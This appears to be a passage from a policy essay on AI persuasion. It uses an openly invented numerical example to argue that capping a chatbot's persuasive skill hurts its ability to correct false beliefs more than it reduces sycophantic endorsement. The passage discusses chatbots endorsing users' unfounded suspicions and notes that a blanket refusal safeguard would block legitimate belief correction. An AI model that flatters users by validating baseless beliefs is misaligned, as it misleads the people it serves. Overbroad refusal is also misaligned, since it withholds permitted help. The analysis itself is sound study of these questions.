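Reply 3 complicates the case against capability limits, because giving the user a convincing account of how plotters behave takes skill at building arguments, and a model with less of that skill would write a weaker reply. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that the factual richness of a model's messages did more to persuade people than personalisation or the size of the model. Rathje and colleagues' experiments, in which one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, suggest that the same is true of validation.

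It would also be worse at talking people out of false beliefs. Suppose that many users each hold a different unfounded suspicion, all at 70%. The chatbot endorses a share q of the suspicions with a supporting argument, which raises the user's confidence by g points. It argues against the rest, lowering confidence by c points. The average change is

q × g − (1 − q) × c.

Suppose a good argument multiplies or divides a user's odds by 4. An endorsement then raises confidence from 70% to 90%, and a correction lowers it to 37%. If the chatbot endorses 60% of the suspicions and corrects the rest, the average user ends up about one point less sure. Now suppose a limit on skill weakens every argument so that it only doubles or halves the odds. An endorsement then raises confidence to 82%, a correction lowers it to 54%, and the average user ends up about one point surer. The limit makes each endorsement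 less harmful, but it weakens each correction even more.

If the developer leaves the chatbot's persuasive skill unchanged but cuts its tendency to endorse unfounded beliefs from 60% to 30%, the average user ends up 17 points less sure. These numbers are invented and assume that users take every argument at face value, but the reason for the difference is general. Reducing skill weakens good and bad arguments alike, whereas reducing the tendency to endorse unfounded beliefs replaces harmful replies with helpful ones.

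The limit in the example reduces a model's skill, whereas most company policies require safeguards once a model passes the threshold. The effect on correction depends on the safeguard. If the developer trains the model to refuse whenever someone asks it to change a person's mind, Costello and colleagues' experiment would no longer work. If the safeguard blocks deception and invented dangers but permits honest argument, the experiment could go ahead. This second safeguard might block Reply 2, which overstates the evidence, but allow a careful Reply 3.

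Supporters of a capability limit can still argue that skill increases the effect of every sycophantic reply. In the example, the more skilful chatbot's endorsement adds 20 points and the weaker one's adds 12. A developer whose model argues exceptionally well therefore has more reason to prevent it from agreeing indiscriminately. A capability threshold could serve this purpose without restricting the skill itself if developers whose models reached it had to meet a stricter standard for sycophancy.

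Validation can also be a capability in the ordinary sense if someone directs a model to do it. A company that runs a companion app could instruct its chatbot to make every user surer of what they already think, much as Conlon and Schwardmann instructed theirs to help people feel confident in their leaning. Current tests assign the model a position, so they would not measure how well it can follow this instruction. An evaluator could test this by giving the model the same instruction and comparing its users' confidence with that of people who had thought about their beliefs on their own.
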